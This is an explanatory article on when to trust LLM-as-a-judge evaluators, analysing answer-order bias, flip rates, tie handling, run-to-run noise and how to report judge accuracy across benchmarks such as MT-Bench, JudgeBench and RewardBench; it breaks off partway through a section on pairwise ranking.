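# Deciding when to trust an automated judge: answer order, accuracy claims and reporting standards

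## What automated judges do and what well-placed trust in them means

An automated judge is a large language model (LLM), run with a fixed prompt and fixed settings, that grades or compares the outputs of AI systems. Researchers usually call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge". *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave it that name and was the first systematic study of it. The paper looked for a practical way to evaluate replies to requests such as "write a travel blog post about Hawaii", which have no single correct answer. A program cannot check such replies against an answer key, and human raters are slow and expensive. A strong language model can rate the replies instead and write out a reason for each verdict.

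Many organisations now use automated judges in place of human reviewers or alongside them, according to *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026), a trade-press report on Google's advice for auditing judges. Evidence that a given judge works well tends to be thin. According to *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), people who validate judges still rely heavily on one figure, the share of test items on which the judge's verdict matches a reference label. The reference label is the verdict that the testers treat as correct, and it comes from human raters or from an objective check such as running a piece of code.

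### From prompt to recorded verdict

Judges work in two main formats. In pairwise judging, the model receives a question and two answers and picks the better answer. In pointwise judging, it grades a single answer.

Zheng and colleagues published their prompts and some of the results, so readers can follow a pairwise judgment from start to finish. Under the prompt's instructions, the model must act as an impartial judge and consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It must give a short explanation before its verdict, and must not favour an answer for its length, its position or the name of the assistant. The verdict must be a letter in double square brackets, either A or B for the better assistant or C for a tie. The user's question and the two answers come after these instructions, with markers to show where each begins and ends.

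In one case, OpenAI's GPT-4 judged two answers to a question about how much Benjamin pays for five novels at $20 each, three history books at $30 each and two philosophy books at $45 each. Assistant A answered $115 and Assistant B answered $295. GPT-4 correctly worked out the subtotals as $100, $90 and $90, but added them up to $295 instead of $280 and returned the letter B. Software can extract that letter and store it beside the question, and the record then shows a win for B.

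The right total is $280, so both answers were wrong. GPT-4 reached $280 when the researchers gave it only the question, but repeated a mistake from one of the answers when the prompt included them. The stored letter doesn't show any of this. Even a sound pairwise verdict only ranks two answers and doesn't show whether either is good enough to use.

*LLM Evaluation* (Raja, 2026), a software developer's account of his own review process, describes a support bot that politely offers a customer 60 days to return a purchase when the company's policy allows 30. Suppose a pointwise judge's prompt says that every claim in the reply must match the policy, then supplies the policy and the reply. The model compares them, notes the mismatch, and ends on a fixed last line, "VERDICT: FAIL", which a script reads and records as a fail. If the prompt leaves out the policy, the judge has nothing to check the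 deadline against, and a courteous wrong reply can pass. Other pointwise judges return a number. For example, the prompt that Zheng and colleagues wrote for single answers asks for a rating from 1 to 10.

Each format has drawbacks. Comparing every system with every other takes 15 pairings for six systems and 190 for twenty, whereas pointwise grading needs one pass per system. But separate grades can miss a small difference between two good answers, and Zheng and colleagues expected absolute scores to shift more than pairwise results when the judge's underlying model changes. Pairwise judging is also prone to position bias, a net tendency to favour the answer in a particular place regardless of its content.

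The prompt belongs in the definition of a judge because it can change the results so much. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade answers to ten maths questions, each in both orders, and counted a failure whenever it accepted an incorrect answer as correct. With the default prompt, it failed 14 times out of 20. When they told it to solve the problem first, it failed 6 times. When they had it solve the problem separately and then pasted that solution into the prompt as a reference, it failed 3 times. An accuracy figure for "GPT-4 as a judge" therefore means little without the prompt that produced it.

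### What organisations do with the verdicts

The simplest use is to estimate a quality rate. An organisation runs the judge over a sample of outputs and reports the share that the judge marks as correct. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes this as common practice. A single wrong verdict matters little here, but the judge's errors skew the rate unless wrong passes and wrong fails happen to balance, which they usually don't.

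Judges also rank systems. Zheng and colleagues ranked six chatbots by the average share of comparisons each one won. The recent commercial ranking behind Fronset's *First-Shown Answers Score Higher, so Small Gaps Are Noise* draws on a pool of 64 judges and more than 100,000 judgments. A judge that inflates every system's scores equally does little harm to a ranking, but one that favors a particular system's style can put the wrong system on top.

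Errors matter more when a judge acts as a gate, because each verdict decides whether a particular output is released. On 2 December 2026, Raja described a working gate in which two judges review his articles and code before release, and each returns a pass or a fail. One sees only the finished page and assesses whether a reader would find it useful and trustworthy. The other gets the draft with source files and logs, and checks each claim against them. Over about 140 review records, they caught different faults. The first found jargon and a wrong title, while the second found wrong counts and causes that the evidence did not support. Raja says he has no human labels for these records and that nothing in his account measures accuracy. The gate catches real faults, but nobody knows how many it misses. A judge can also be used in a similar way to choose the best of several candidate answers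 while a system is running.

Finally, verdicts can train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose between pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts the original model so that its answers earn higher scores. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, set out the arithmetic. If the reward model gives two answers the scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that people prefer the first is

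exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, and a lead of one point gives the higher-scoring answer about a 73% chance. A typical reward model returns only a number, while a prompted judge writes text, but Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) note in *JudgeBench* that a judge's preferences can also be used for training. Errors are especially troublesome there, because if a judge repeatedly prefers a certain kind of bad answer, training pushes the model towards producing it.

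### Three test sets and what their labels mean

Many published figures on judges come from three public test sets. These sets are not interchangeable, because their reference labels record different things.

Zheng and colleagues built MT-Bench, which records human preferences. It has 80 two-part questions in eight categories, from roleplay to maths. Its 58 raters, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which of two chatbots answered better.

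The labels in JudgeBench are based on objective correctness. Tan and colleagues assembled 350 pairs of answers to hard questions in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Each pair has one correct answer and one with subtle errors. The same model wrote both answers in a pair, so differences in style give a judge little help.

RewardBench pairs prompts on chat, safety and reasoning with a chosen answer and a rejected one, both verified by people. Lambert and colleagues designed it for reward models, which score the two answers separately and get a point when the chosen answer scores higher. Models score about 20 points lower on average on its harder successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025).

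On MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with the human raters 85% of the time when ties were excluded, and the raters agreed with each other 81% of the time. That result did a lot to win acceptance for automated judges. Tan and colleagues objected that preference is a poor guide to truth on difficult material, because raters who are short of time may choose the longer or more plausible-sounding answer. They argued that a judge should check first whether an answer follows the instructions, then whether it is correct, and then its style. The objection is a good one for maths and code, but it is weaker where an organisation wants to know which reply people prefer, as it might with the tone of a customer email.

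### Trusting a judge the right amount

Engineers and psychologists were studying how far people should rely on imperfect machines long before language models arrived. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley classified the ways people go wrong with automation. Misuse is overreliance, where people stop monitoring the machine or let it bias their decisions. Disuse is neglecting a machine that could have helped, often because it gives false alarms. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a task without due regard for the effect on the people who work with the result.

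False alarms often come from ignoring how rare a fault is, and this also applies to a judge that blocks outputs it considers faulty. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 outputs are faulty, and the judge wrongly blocks 5% of the sound ones. It will block about 50 sound outputs and at most 10 faulty ones. Staff who keep finding nothing wrong with flagged outputs will soon start to ignore the flags, including the correct ones.

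*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. Trust is roughly the expectation that something will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. It influences reliance but doesn't determine it, since an operator may trust a machine and still lack the time to switch it on. Lee and See use "calibration" to mean the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capabilities. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty overtrusted a navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, is trust that falls short of the system's capabilities. Some paper-mill operators, for example, rejected automated controllers and so lost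 part of the benefit.

For an organisation with an automated judge, what counts is which verdicts it acts on and which it sends to a person. Trust calibration means matching reliance on the judge to how well it performs in that particular use.

Lee and See used the term functional specificity for trust that varies with the separate functions of a system, rather than one level of trust for the whole. The GPT-4 judge of 2023 shows why this is useful. It matched human preferences about as well as another human did, but with the same default prompt it accepted wrong maths answers most of the time. Any single level of trust in that judge would have been too low for judging preferences or too high for grading maths.

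An accurate test result can still lead people to trust a judge too much. Norman and colleagues ran 21 judges through all three test sets in March and April 2026. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B matched the human label on 84% of MT-Bench comparisons, excluding ties, which put it level with much newer models. On JudgeBench it picked the correct answer 66% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. A team that saw the MT-Bench figure and used the model to check code or calculations would be relying on an ability that MT-Bench had barely tested.

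Relying on old results is the easiest way to trust automated judges too little. In 2024 Tan and colleagues reported that strong models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, did only slightly better than guessing on JudgeBench. When Norman and colleagues ran the same test set, GPT-4o scored 67% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96%. An organisation that still sends every such comparison to hurried human raters because "judges can't do reasoning" may be paying more for worse verdicts. The 96% needs some care because Norman and colleagues took one judgment per pair, while Tan and colleagues used a stricter rule, running each pair in both orders and marking contradictory verdicts as wrong. The comparison between GPT-4o's 67% and Gemini's 96% is still fair, since both were scored under the easier rule.

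Two other ideas share the word "calibration", and they are easy to confuse. Some judges report a confidence with each verdict. Arize's *Jev-as-a-judge*, the documentation for an experimental feature in a commercial evaluation product, describes a model that returns a label and a confidence score with no written explanation. Such a judge has well-calibrated confidence if, among the verdicts it marks as 80% certain, about 80% are right. Calibration in this sense does not make a judge useful. A judge that picks between two answers at random and always reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its verdicts give no reason to prefer either answer. An organisation can also place the right amount of trust in a judge that reports no confidence, provided it has measured how often the judge errs.

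A calibration set is a collection of items that both people and the judge have graded. Lee and colleagues use one to estimate the share of correct answers that the judge accepts and the share of incorrect answers that it rejects. This is one of the better tools available for deciding how much to rely on a judge. But before an organisation acts on the judge's verdicts, it still has to decide what to measure, on which items, and how good the result must be for the job.

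## How answer order inflates a judge's measured accuracy

The simplest test of a pairwise judge shows it each pair of answers once, in a single order. The judge's naive accuracy is the share of pairs on which it matches the reference label. If the judge tends to prefer the first answer and most of the correct answers come first, that preference raises its naive accuracy. Running every pair again with the answers swapped shows by how much.

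### Sorting pairs by the two verdicts

Assume for now that each pair has exactly one correct answer, that the judge must name a winner, and that it would repeat its verdict if someone sent it the same prompt again. The two runs can then end in only four ways. Each gets a letter for its share of the pairs:

- c: the judge picks the correct answer in both orders.
- w: the judge picks the wrong answer in both orders.
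- a: the judge picks whichever answer comes first, both times.
- b: the judge picks whichever answer comes second, both times.

The running example is an invented judge tested on 100 pairs, with c = 60, w = 10, a = 24 and b = 6. On the 30 pairs counted in a and b, the judge chose the same position in both orders, so it was right in one order and wrong in the other.

Now suppose the testers had run each pair only once, and let s be the share of pairs in which the correct answer came first. The c pairs count as correct in any order, and the w pairs never do. An a pair counts as correct only if the correct answer came first, and a b pair only if it came second. So

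naive accuracy = c + a·s + b·(1 − s).

This holds exactly if the correct answer is always in the same position, and on average if the testers shuffle the answers at random. The example judge scores 60 + 24 = 84% when the correct answer is always first and 60 + 6 = 66% when it is always second. The judge and the questions are the same in both cases, and the 18-point gap is a − b.

Running both orders gives four more measures:

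- Order-balanced accuracy is the average over the two orders, c + (a + b)/2. For the example judge it is 75%.
- Both-orders accuracy is the share of pairs that the judge gets right twice, which is c, or 60%.
- The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the chosen answer changes with the order, a + b, or 30%.
- The net lean to the first place is (a − b)/2, or 9 points.

The net lean is the least obvious of these. The answer in first place wins 118 of the 200 verdicts, or 59%, which is 9 points more than an even split. Norman and colleagues measure position bias the same way, as the distance between 50% and the first place's share of wins, ignoring direction.

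Naive accuracy exceeds order-balanced accuracy by (s − ½)(a − b), so a mildly uneven test set inflates the result only slightly. If the correct answer comes first in 60% of pairs, the example judge gains 1.8 points. It gains the full 9 points only when the correct answer always comes first.

Whether 75% or 60% is the better summary depends on the use. A team that will run the judge once per pair, in random order, can expect 75% of the verdicts to be right. The 60% figure measures how often the judge picks the better answer in both orders. Readers can often calculate this second figure from other people's results, because both-orders accuracy equals order-balanced accuracy minus half the flip rate.

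Measuring the flip rate or the net lean does not require reference labels. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* that swapping two summaries cannot change which one is better, so a verdict that changes with the order must be wrong at least once. An organisation can therefore count flips on its own live data before anyone has labelled it.

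### What the measures do with useless judges

Judges that plainly can't tell which answer is better are a good test of the measures. The table compares the running example with three such judges. One always picks the first answer, one tosses a coin for every verdict, and one always picks the longer answer on a test set where the longer answer is correct half the time. The coin-tosser's figures are averages over many tosses.

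| Judge | Accuracy, correct answer always first | Accuracy, correct answer always second | Order-balanced accuracy | Both-orders accuracy | Flip rate | Net lean to first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 84% | 66% | 75% | 60% | 30% | 9 points |
| Always picks the first answer | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 100% | 50 points |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% | 50% | 0 points |
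| Always picks the longer answer | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0 points |

The judge that always picks the first answer scores 100%, 50% or 0%, depending on the measure and the layout. Order-balanced accuracy is the only accuracy column in which all three useless judges get the same score, which is a good reason to prefer it as the headline figure.

The chance baseline for both-orders accuracy is 25%, because a judge that guesses at random has to be right twice. Comparing both-orders accuracy with 50% therefore makes a judge look worse than it is. This matters when reading JudgeBench results scored under the strict rule of Tan and colleagues, which marks contradictory verdicts as wrong. A judge that scores a little over 50% under that rule does much better than random guessing, but not much better than a judge that consistently follows an irrelevant habit, such as picking the longer answer.

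The bottom row also shows that a low flip rate rules out only one kind of failure. That judge is useless even though its verdict never changes when the answers swap places.

### Two benchmarks that put the correct answer first

A test set can easily end up with every correct answer in the same position. Preference datasets usually store a "chosen" answer followed by a "rejected" one, so a program that reads the columns from left to right will always show the judge the chosen answer first.

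Norman and colleagues describe this problem in RewardBench. For judges that write out their verdicts, the standard code that feeds test items to the model puts every chosen answer in place A. A judge that always picks the first answer would therefore score 100%. Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance, is exactly zero for every judge because the reference label never varies. On such a test set, the example judge would answer "A" 84 times out of 100 and match the label 84 times. Randomly shuffling its verdicts among the pairs would still give 84 matches, so the agreement expected by chance equals the observed agreement.

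After Norman and colleagues shuffled the answers within each pair, as the benchmark's official script also does, kappa ranged from 0.616 to 0.898 across the judges. The earlier kappa of zero reflected the layout of the answers and had nothing to do with the judges' ability. That zero was at least an obvious sign of a problem, whereas an accuracy of 84% from the same verdicts would have raised no suspicion.

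In the other case, *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, 2026) tested whether judges keep the same verdict when a prompt is reworded without changing its meaning. The consistency score is the share of reworded prompts on which the judge gives the same verdict as before. In the first version, eight of the nine judges got a perfect 1.000 by answering "A" every time when choosing the preferred answer, and all nine did so when choosing the more relevant passage.

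Bellibatlu suspected position bias but noted that the test could not rule out a dataset in which A really was the better answer. The first version of the dataset did in fact put the correct answer first in every pair. On such a set, a judge that always picks A gives the same verdicts as a judge that is always right, and both look perfectly consistent.

The revised benchmark runs each comparison in both orders, so a judge that always answers "A" scores 50%. Across 25 judges, the median share of "A" verdicts was 52% for relevance and 50% for preference, and no judge exceeded 60% on either task. Many of the "A" verdicts in the first version were therefore probably correct answers rather than signs of bias, although the revised test used a different set of judges. The first version's flawed layout could hide a real bias or make a sound judge look biased.

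### Whether shuffling is enough

Many teams randomise the order of the answers and take no further steps. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) is a recent example. Its judges ranked answers from five models, and a check of 15,000 rankings found only a small position bias. Answers in each position ranked first between 17.9% and 22.4% of the time, compared with the 20% expected without bias. The researchers then randomised the order for every call to the judge.

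They are right about averages. With s = ½, naive accuracy is c + (a + b)/2, which is the order-balanced figure. In a ranking of several models, the lean also cancels out if each model's answers come first equally often. Someone who needs only an average over a large test set can reasonably shuffle and do nothing more.

On a small test set, though, the shuffle adds random variation to the measured accuracy. For 70 of the 100 pairs in the running example, the order makes no difference. On the other 30, whether the judge is right depends only on the shuffle. It gets an average of 15 of those right, with a standard deviation of √(30 × ¼), or about 2.7. About one shuffle in twenty would give the same judge an accuracy below 70% or above 80% on the same pairs. Running both orders removes this variation.

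A bigger problem is that the average doesn't show how many individual verdicts depend on the order. A judge with an order-balanced accuracy of 75% can have any flip rate from 0% to 50%. The upper limit is twice the error rate, so even at 95% accuracy, up to one pair in ten could flip. If the 10 pairs that the example judge gets wrong both times and 10 of the pairs it gets right both times all became flips, the flip rate would rise from 30% to 50%, but the order-balanced accuracy would stay at 75%.

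*The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) reports a similar result in practice. Some evaluation tools save money by reading the verdict from the probabilities the model assigns to its first word, without letting it write anything. On 924 pairs where the judge would not have opened with a verdict, verdicts read this way flipped 89.7% of the time when the answers swapped places, compared with 47.5% when the judge wrote its reply first. Yet the choice of method changed accuracy by less than one point in seven of the ten conditions tested, so a team measuring only accuracy would have seen almost no difference between the methods.

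A small average lean doesn't show that a judge is consistent either, because leans in opposite directions cancel. Vardasbi, Penha and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Repetition for Mitigating Position Bias in LLM-Based Ranking*, tested three unnamed language models at Spotify. On one dataset of preferred and rejected answers, one of the models favoured the first place on 30% of pairs and the second place on 33%. Its average lean was therefore close to zero, but its verdict was fully consistent on only 37% of pairs. Subtracting a fixed correction can't repair such a judge, because the favoured place changes from pair to pair.

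Verdicts that change when the two answers are swapped do the most harm where an organisation acts on each one. If the judge chooses which of two replies a customer sees, every such verdict means that the customer sees a different reply depending on the order in which the judge read them.

An evaluation can keep both the average and the information about fragile verdicts. In *What Proves You Wrong*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had a judge compare 1,200 pairs of research proposals written by four models, running each pair in both orders. They combined each pair's two verdicts into one outcome, order-stable if the same proposal won twice and order-sensitive otherwise. They used the 950 stable pairs for the ranking and reported the 250 sensitive pairs separately. They objected to plain averaging because it erases the difference between the two groups.

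Wang and colleagues checked whether leaving out a fifth of the data distorted the ranking. Counting all 250 sensitive pairs as ties left it unchanged. When they assigned those pairs in the most damaging way, the top two models still finished above the bottom two, but the order within each half could reverse. These results are much more useful than a bare ranking because they show that the split between the halves is robust, while the order within each half depends partly on verdicts that changed with answer order.

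### When the judge may call a tie

The four-way sorting assumes that the judge must pick a winner. Many prompts also allow a tie, which requires extra categories. Zarei and colleagues sort pairs by whether the winner stays the same, the winner reverses, only one order produces a tie, or both orders do.

Suppose the example judge can now declare ties. It picks the same winner in both orders on 62 pairs, reverses its choice on 10, declares a tie in one order on 18, and declares a tie in both on 10. Its strict reversal rate is 10%. Zarei and colleagues' broader measure, total order disagreement, also counts the 18 one-sided ties, which gives 28%. Wang and colleagues class a pair as order-sensitive if either run ends in a tie, so their rule adds the 10 pairs tied in both orders and gives 38%.

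All three figures describe the same verdicts. A vendor could announce that a tie option had cut its judge's flip rate from 30% to 10%, although the verdict still changed with the order on 28 pairs. Tie options can also bring real improvement. Zarei and colleagues combined one with a prompt that made the judge assess each criterion separately, and total order disagreement fell by 44% to 65% in every setting they tried. But when a judge may call ties, its flip rate is hard to interpret unless the report states which rule it used to count flips.

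Measuring accuracy also requires a rule for scoring ties, and a common one gives each tie half a point. Under that rule, a judge that calls every pair a tie has an order-balanced accuracy of 50%, the same as a judge that always picks the first answer. Reporting the share of ties separately distinguishes the two.

The rate at which a judge's verdicts would match by chance also varies. *MIMEO* (Kassis, 2026), a study of files that help AI agents draw on a named expert's work, used four judges to compare pieces of advice in both orders. On one set of engineering tasks, a DeepSeek model gave matching verdicts on only 32% of pairs. Kassis warns against comparing such figures with 50%, because the right baseline depends on how often the judge uses each verdict. A judge that picked at random among a win, a loss and a tie, with equal chances, would match itself on 33% of pairs. A judge that also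 picked at random, but called a tie 80% of the time and split the rest evenly between wins and losses, would match itself on 66%.

### Separating order from noise

The sorting also assumed that the judge would repeat its verdict on an identical prompt. Language models choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Even at temperature 0, which should remove the randomness, commercial models don't always give the same answer twice. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports on ten identical runs of 5,000 comparisons from Arena-Hard, a public test of chatbots, with the model version fixed and the temperature at 0. On average, two runs disagreed on 4.9% of the comparisons, and 12.5% changed verdict at least once across the ten runs.

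So some verdicts would have flipped even if nobody had swapped the answers. In the extreme case, a judge that tosses a coin has a flip rate of 50% but no sensitivity to order. To measure the effect of order, testers need to repeat each comparison in the same order as well as in reverse, and compare the two rates of disagreement.

The comparison has a neat form. For a given pair, let p be the probability that the judge picks a particular answer when that answer comes first, and q the probability that it picks the same answer when it comes second. Two runs in opposite orders disagree with probability

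p(1 − q) + q(1 − p).

Two runs in the same order disagree with probability 2p(1 − p) or 2q(1 − q), depending on the order. The average of those is

p(1 − p) + q(1 − q).

Subtracting the second expression from the first leaves (p − q)². If order makes no difference, p equals q and the result is zero. Bellibatlu uses the same subtraction to separate the effect of rewording a prompt from ordinary noise.

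If the example judge changed 5 of its 100 verdicts when rerun with the answers in the same order, answer order would account for about 25 percentage points of its 30% flip rate. The correction for rerun changes is small when a judge is this consistent.

For a noisy judge, the subtraction can make a large order effect look small. Suppose a judge picks an answer 90% of the time when it comes first and 60% of the time when it comes second. Runs in opposite orders disagree 42% of the time and runs in the same order 33% of the time. The remainder is only 9 points because it is the square of the 30-point gap (0.3² = 0.09). Bellibatlu found the same pattern with rewording and declined to interpret results from any judge that repeated itself on fewer than 90% of identical prompts. A similar cut-off would help testers who measure order effects.

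### The cost of running both orders

Running both orders doubles the number of calls, but the expense is trivial in a validation test. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) measured a cost of about $12 per 1,000 judgments for OpenAI's GPT-6 at its low reasoning setting. At that price, judging 100 pairs in both orders costs about $2.40, so a team that has paid people to label those pairs can afford to run the second order.

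In daily use the extra cost is larger, at $12,000 for a million comparisons. And if the two runs contradict each other, the team still has no verdict. One remedy is to run each order many times and take a majority vote. Vardasbi and colleagues used 12 runs per order, or 24 calls for each pair, and found that accuracy stopped improving beyond that.

Their method, adaptive repetition, aims to get the same result with fewer calls. It starts with one run in each order and stops if both pick the same answer. Otherwise, it repeats both orders until one answer has more votes or the pair reaches 24 calls, which counts as a tie.

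The method works because, for nearly all pairs, the judge's verdict was completely stable in at least one of the two orders. The exceptions made up 0.7% to 6.3% of pairs, depending on the model and dataset. Vardasbi and colleagues suggest that when the judge's preferred answer is also in the position it favours, the two preferences reinforce each other and the verdict never changes. In the other order they conflict, and the verdict sometimes changes between runs. Suppose a judge picks answer X three times out of three in one order, and in the other order picks Y twice, then X. The vote is now four to two for X, and further runs will rarely overturn it, because the judge keeps picking X in the first order.

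This took 3.1 to 9.4 calls per pair on average and matched the accuracy of the full 24-call vote in every case. A second version asks the judge how confident it is, uses the replies to predict which pairs will stay deadlocked, and stops sooner on those. It needed 2.4 to 4.7 calls and was slightly less accurate. Both versions were clearly more accurate than one run in each order.

For the example judge, 70 pairs would stop after two calls. Even if the other 30 all ran to the limit, the total would be 860 calls, compared with 2,400 for the full vote. The method needs some randomness in the judge. If the judge returns the same verdict every time, repeating a deadlocked pair costs money without breaking the deadlock. Testers should also record the first run in each order before the voting starts, because the flip rate can't be recovered from the final verdicts.

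### Counting pairs, not verdicts

Testing 100 pairs in both orders produces 200 verdicts. Wang and colleagues warn that treating these as independent observations doubles the apparent sample size. The two verdicts on a pair concern the same question and answers, so the second adds much less information than a new pair would.

Treating a judge's verdicts as independent understates the margin of error most when the judge is consistent. Under that assumption, an order-balanced accuracy of 75% has a margin of about 6.0 points either way at the 95% level. The correct calculation gives each pair a single score: 1 if the judge was right twice, ½ if it flipped, and 0 if it was wrong twice. The margin for the example judge is then 6.6 points. But for a judge that also scores 75% and never flips, it is 8.5 points, because the second verdict always repeats the first and the extra 100 verdicts add no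 information about its accuracy.

Sometimes even the pair is too small a unit for estimating uncertainty. Wang and colleagues built six pairs from each of 200 sets of research papers, so pairs from the same set have a lot in common. They used the bootstrap, which redraws the test items at random thousands of times and recomputes the result each time. When they redrew whole sets of papers instead of single pairs, the margins of error grew by 11% to 27%, though the ranking stayed the same. Li and colleagues likewise redrew by source question, keeping every run of a pair together. If the 100 pairs in a test came from only 20 customer questions, the testers should redraw by question, keeping all the pairs from each question together.

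## How strongly order sways judges in use

Researchers have tested automated judges by swapping the order of answers since the first systematic study in 2023. In that study, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each opening question in MT-Bench twice, which produced 80 pairs of very similar answers. They then showed every pair to three judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times on 65.0% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46.2% and Claude-v1 on 23.8%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured the answer shown first.

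Those numbers come from a deliberately difficult test in which even people could not always tell the two answers apart. When GPT-4 compared answers from GPT-3.5 with answers from the much weaker LLaMA-13B, it was consistent 98.8% of the time. Claude-v1's poor result came partly from a preference for the name "Assistant A". After the researchers renamed the assistants in the prompt, its consistency rose to 56.2% and its remaining bias shifted to the second answer.

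Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, extended the test to 15 judges and more than 150,000 judgments. They used three measures:

- Repetition stability is the share of the most common verdict when the judge sees an identical prompt several times.
- Position consistency is the share of pairs on which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders.
- Preference fairness runs from −1, for a judge that always picks the first answer, to +1, for one that always picks the second.

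The most capable judges had a repetition stability above 0.95, whereas choosing at random between two options would average 0.75 over the three repeats that Shi and colleagues used. Random variation therefore can't explain most of the flips they saw. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest position consistency on MT-Bench, at 82%. Claude 3 Haiku scored 57% there and only 23% on DevBench, a set of software-development tasks.

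The direction of the position bias also depended on the task. GPT-4 favoured the second answer very slightly on MT-Bench (+0.02) and the first answer on DevBench (−0.13). Claude 3.5 Sonnet was almost neutral on MT-Bench (+0.01) but clearly favoured the second answer on DevBench (+0.22). A correction estimated on one task could therefore make verdicts worse on another.

### Twenty-one judges under the same conditions

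Norman and colleagues ran the largest recent test, which produced about 541,000 judgments in three parts. Their 21 judges came from nine providers and ranged from Mixtral 8x22B, released in April 2024, to models released in March 2026. In the first part, they compared every judge's verdicts with the reference labels in MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench. In the second, 17 of the judges repeated each MT-Bench and JudgeBench comparison three to five times, in both orders. In the third, they measured position bias for all 21 judges by running MT-Bench in both orders.

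All the judges ran at temperature 0. Several of the models normally reason at length before they answer, and Norman and colleagues turned this off or limited it where they could. That made the judges easier to compare and kept long reasoning from cutting off the verdict. But they say their results don't describe a judge that is allowed to reason first, even if the model is the same.

Position bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. The median flip rate was about 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench. The table shows nine of the 17 judges that have results for all three columns.

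| Judge | Position bias, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.037 | 5.2% | 11.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.057 | 7.7% | 25.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.041 | 12.3% | 16.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.047 | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% |
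| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% |

The invented judge from the previous section, which had a flip rate of 30%, would be the least consistent judge on MT-Bench. On JudgeBench, Qwen 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini both had flip rates above 30%.

When a judge must pick a winner, moving every correct answer from second place to first can't change its accuracy by more than its flip rate. That limit is 2 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro on JudgeBench and 38 points for GPT-4o-mini.

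Thirteen of the 17 judges flipped more often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. The paper highlights Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as exceptions, and its results show that GPT-5.4 and MiniMax M2.7 also flipped less on JudgeBench. JudgeBench is the harder test because one answer contains a subtle error, but a judge that finds the error has an obvious winner to choose. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the JudgeBench label about 96% of the time, so they rarely had to choose between answers that looked equally good to them. On MT-Bench, judges decide which of two replies people prefer, and the replies often differ little. The MT-Bench prompt also allowed ties, and a change from a win to a tie counts as a flip, so the two columns are only roughly comparable.

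### Checking the bias figures against the flip rates

MiniMax M2.7 has one of the lower position-bias figures in the table, 0.020, but its verdict changed with the answer order on 18.1% of MT-Bench pairs. A buyer who saw only the bias figure would think it was one of the steadiest judges. The judges in *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, also favoured the first answer only moderately, with an average position score of +0.14, but kept their verdict in just 64.8% of comparisons.

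A judge that must choose a winner shouldn't have a large position bias but few flips. Each flip adds at most half a pair to the bias, so the bias can't exceed half the flip rate. Qwen 3 8B's flip rate of 18.9% would allow a position bias of about 0.095 at most, yet Norman and colleagues list 0.192. Nine of the 17 judges exceed this limit on MT-Bench, and four of those nine have a listed bias larger than their flip rate.

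Ties are one possible explanation. Suppose a judge has no preference for either position, never changes its verdict, and calls 20% of pairs a tie. The first and second answers then each win 40% of verdicts. If the calculation takes the distance between 50% and the first answer's 40%, it gives a position bias of 0.10 for a judge that has none. Ties could also hide a real preference. If the first answer wins 50% of verdicts, the second wins 30% and the rest are ties, the same calculation gives zero.

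The published figures may also use a different scale, such as the first answer's share of wins minus the second's. That would double every value and raise the limit to the full flip rate. Qwen 3 8B would then exceed the limit by only 0.3 points, which could easily be noise because the bias and flip figures came from separate runs. Either way, the flip rates are the safer guide to these judges. The bias column still suggests that Qwen 3 8B leans much more than most, but small differences between the other judges may reflect how often they called ties.

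### Close pairs and clear ones

The contrast between similar and very different answers in the 2023 test holds generally. Shi and colleagues found that judges became more consistent as the quality gap between two answers grew, while prompt length made very little difference. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) asked what this means for a team that uses a judge to rank many items.

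Their argument starts from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise results into a ranking. The model gives each item a strength, and if the strengths of two items differ by Δ, the stronger one wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−Δ)).

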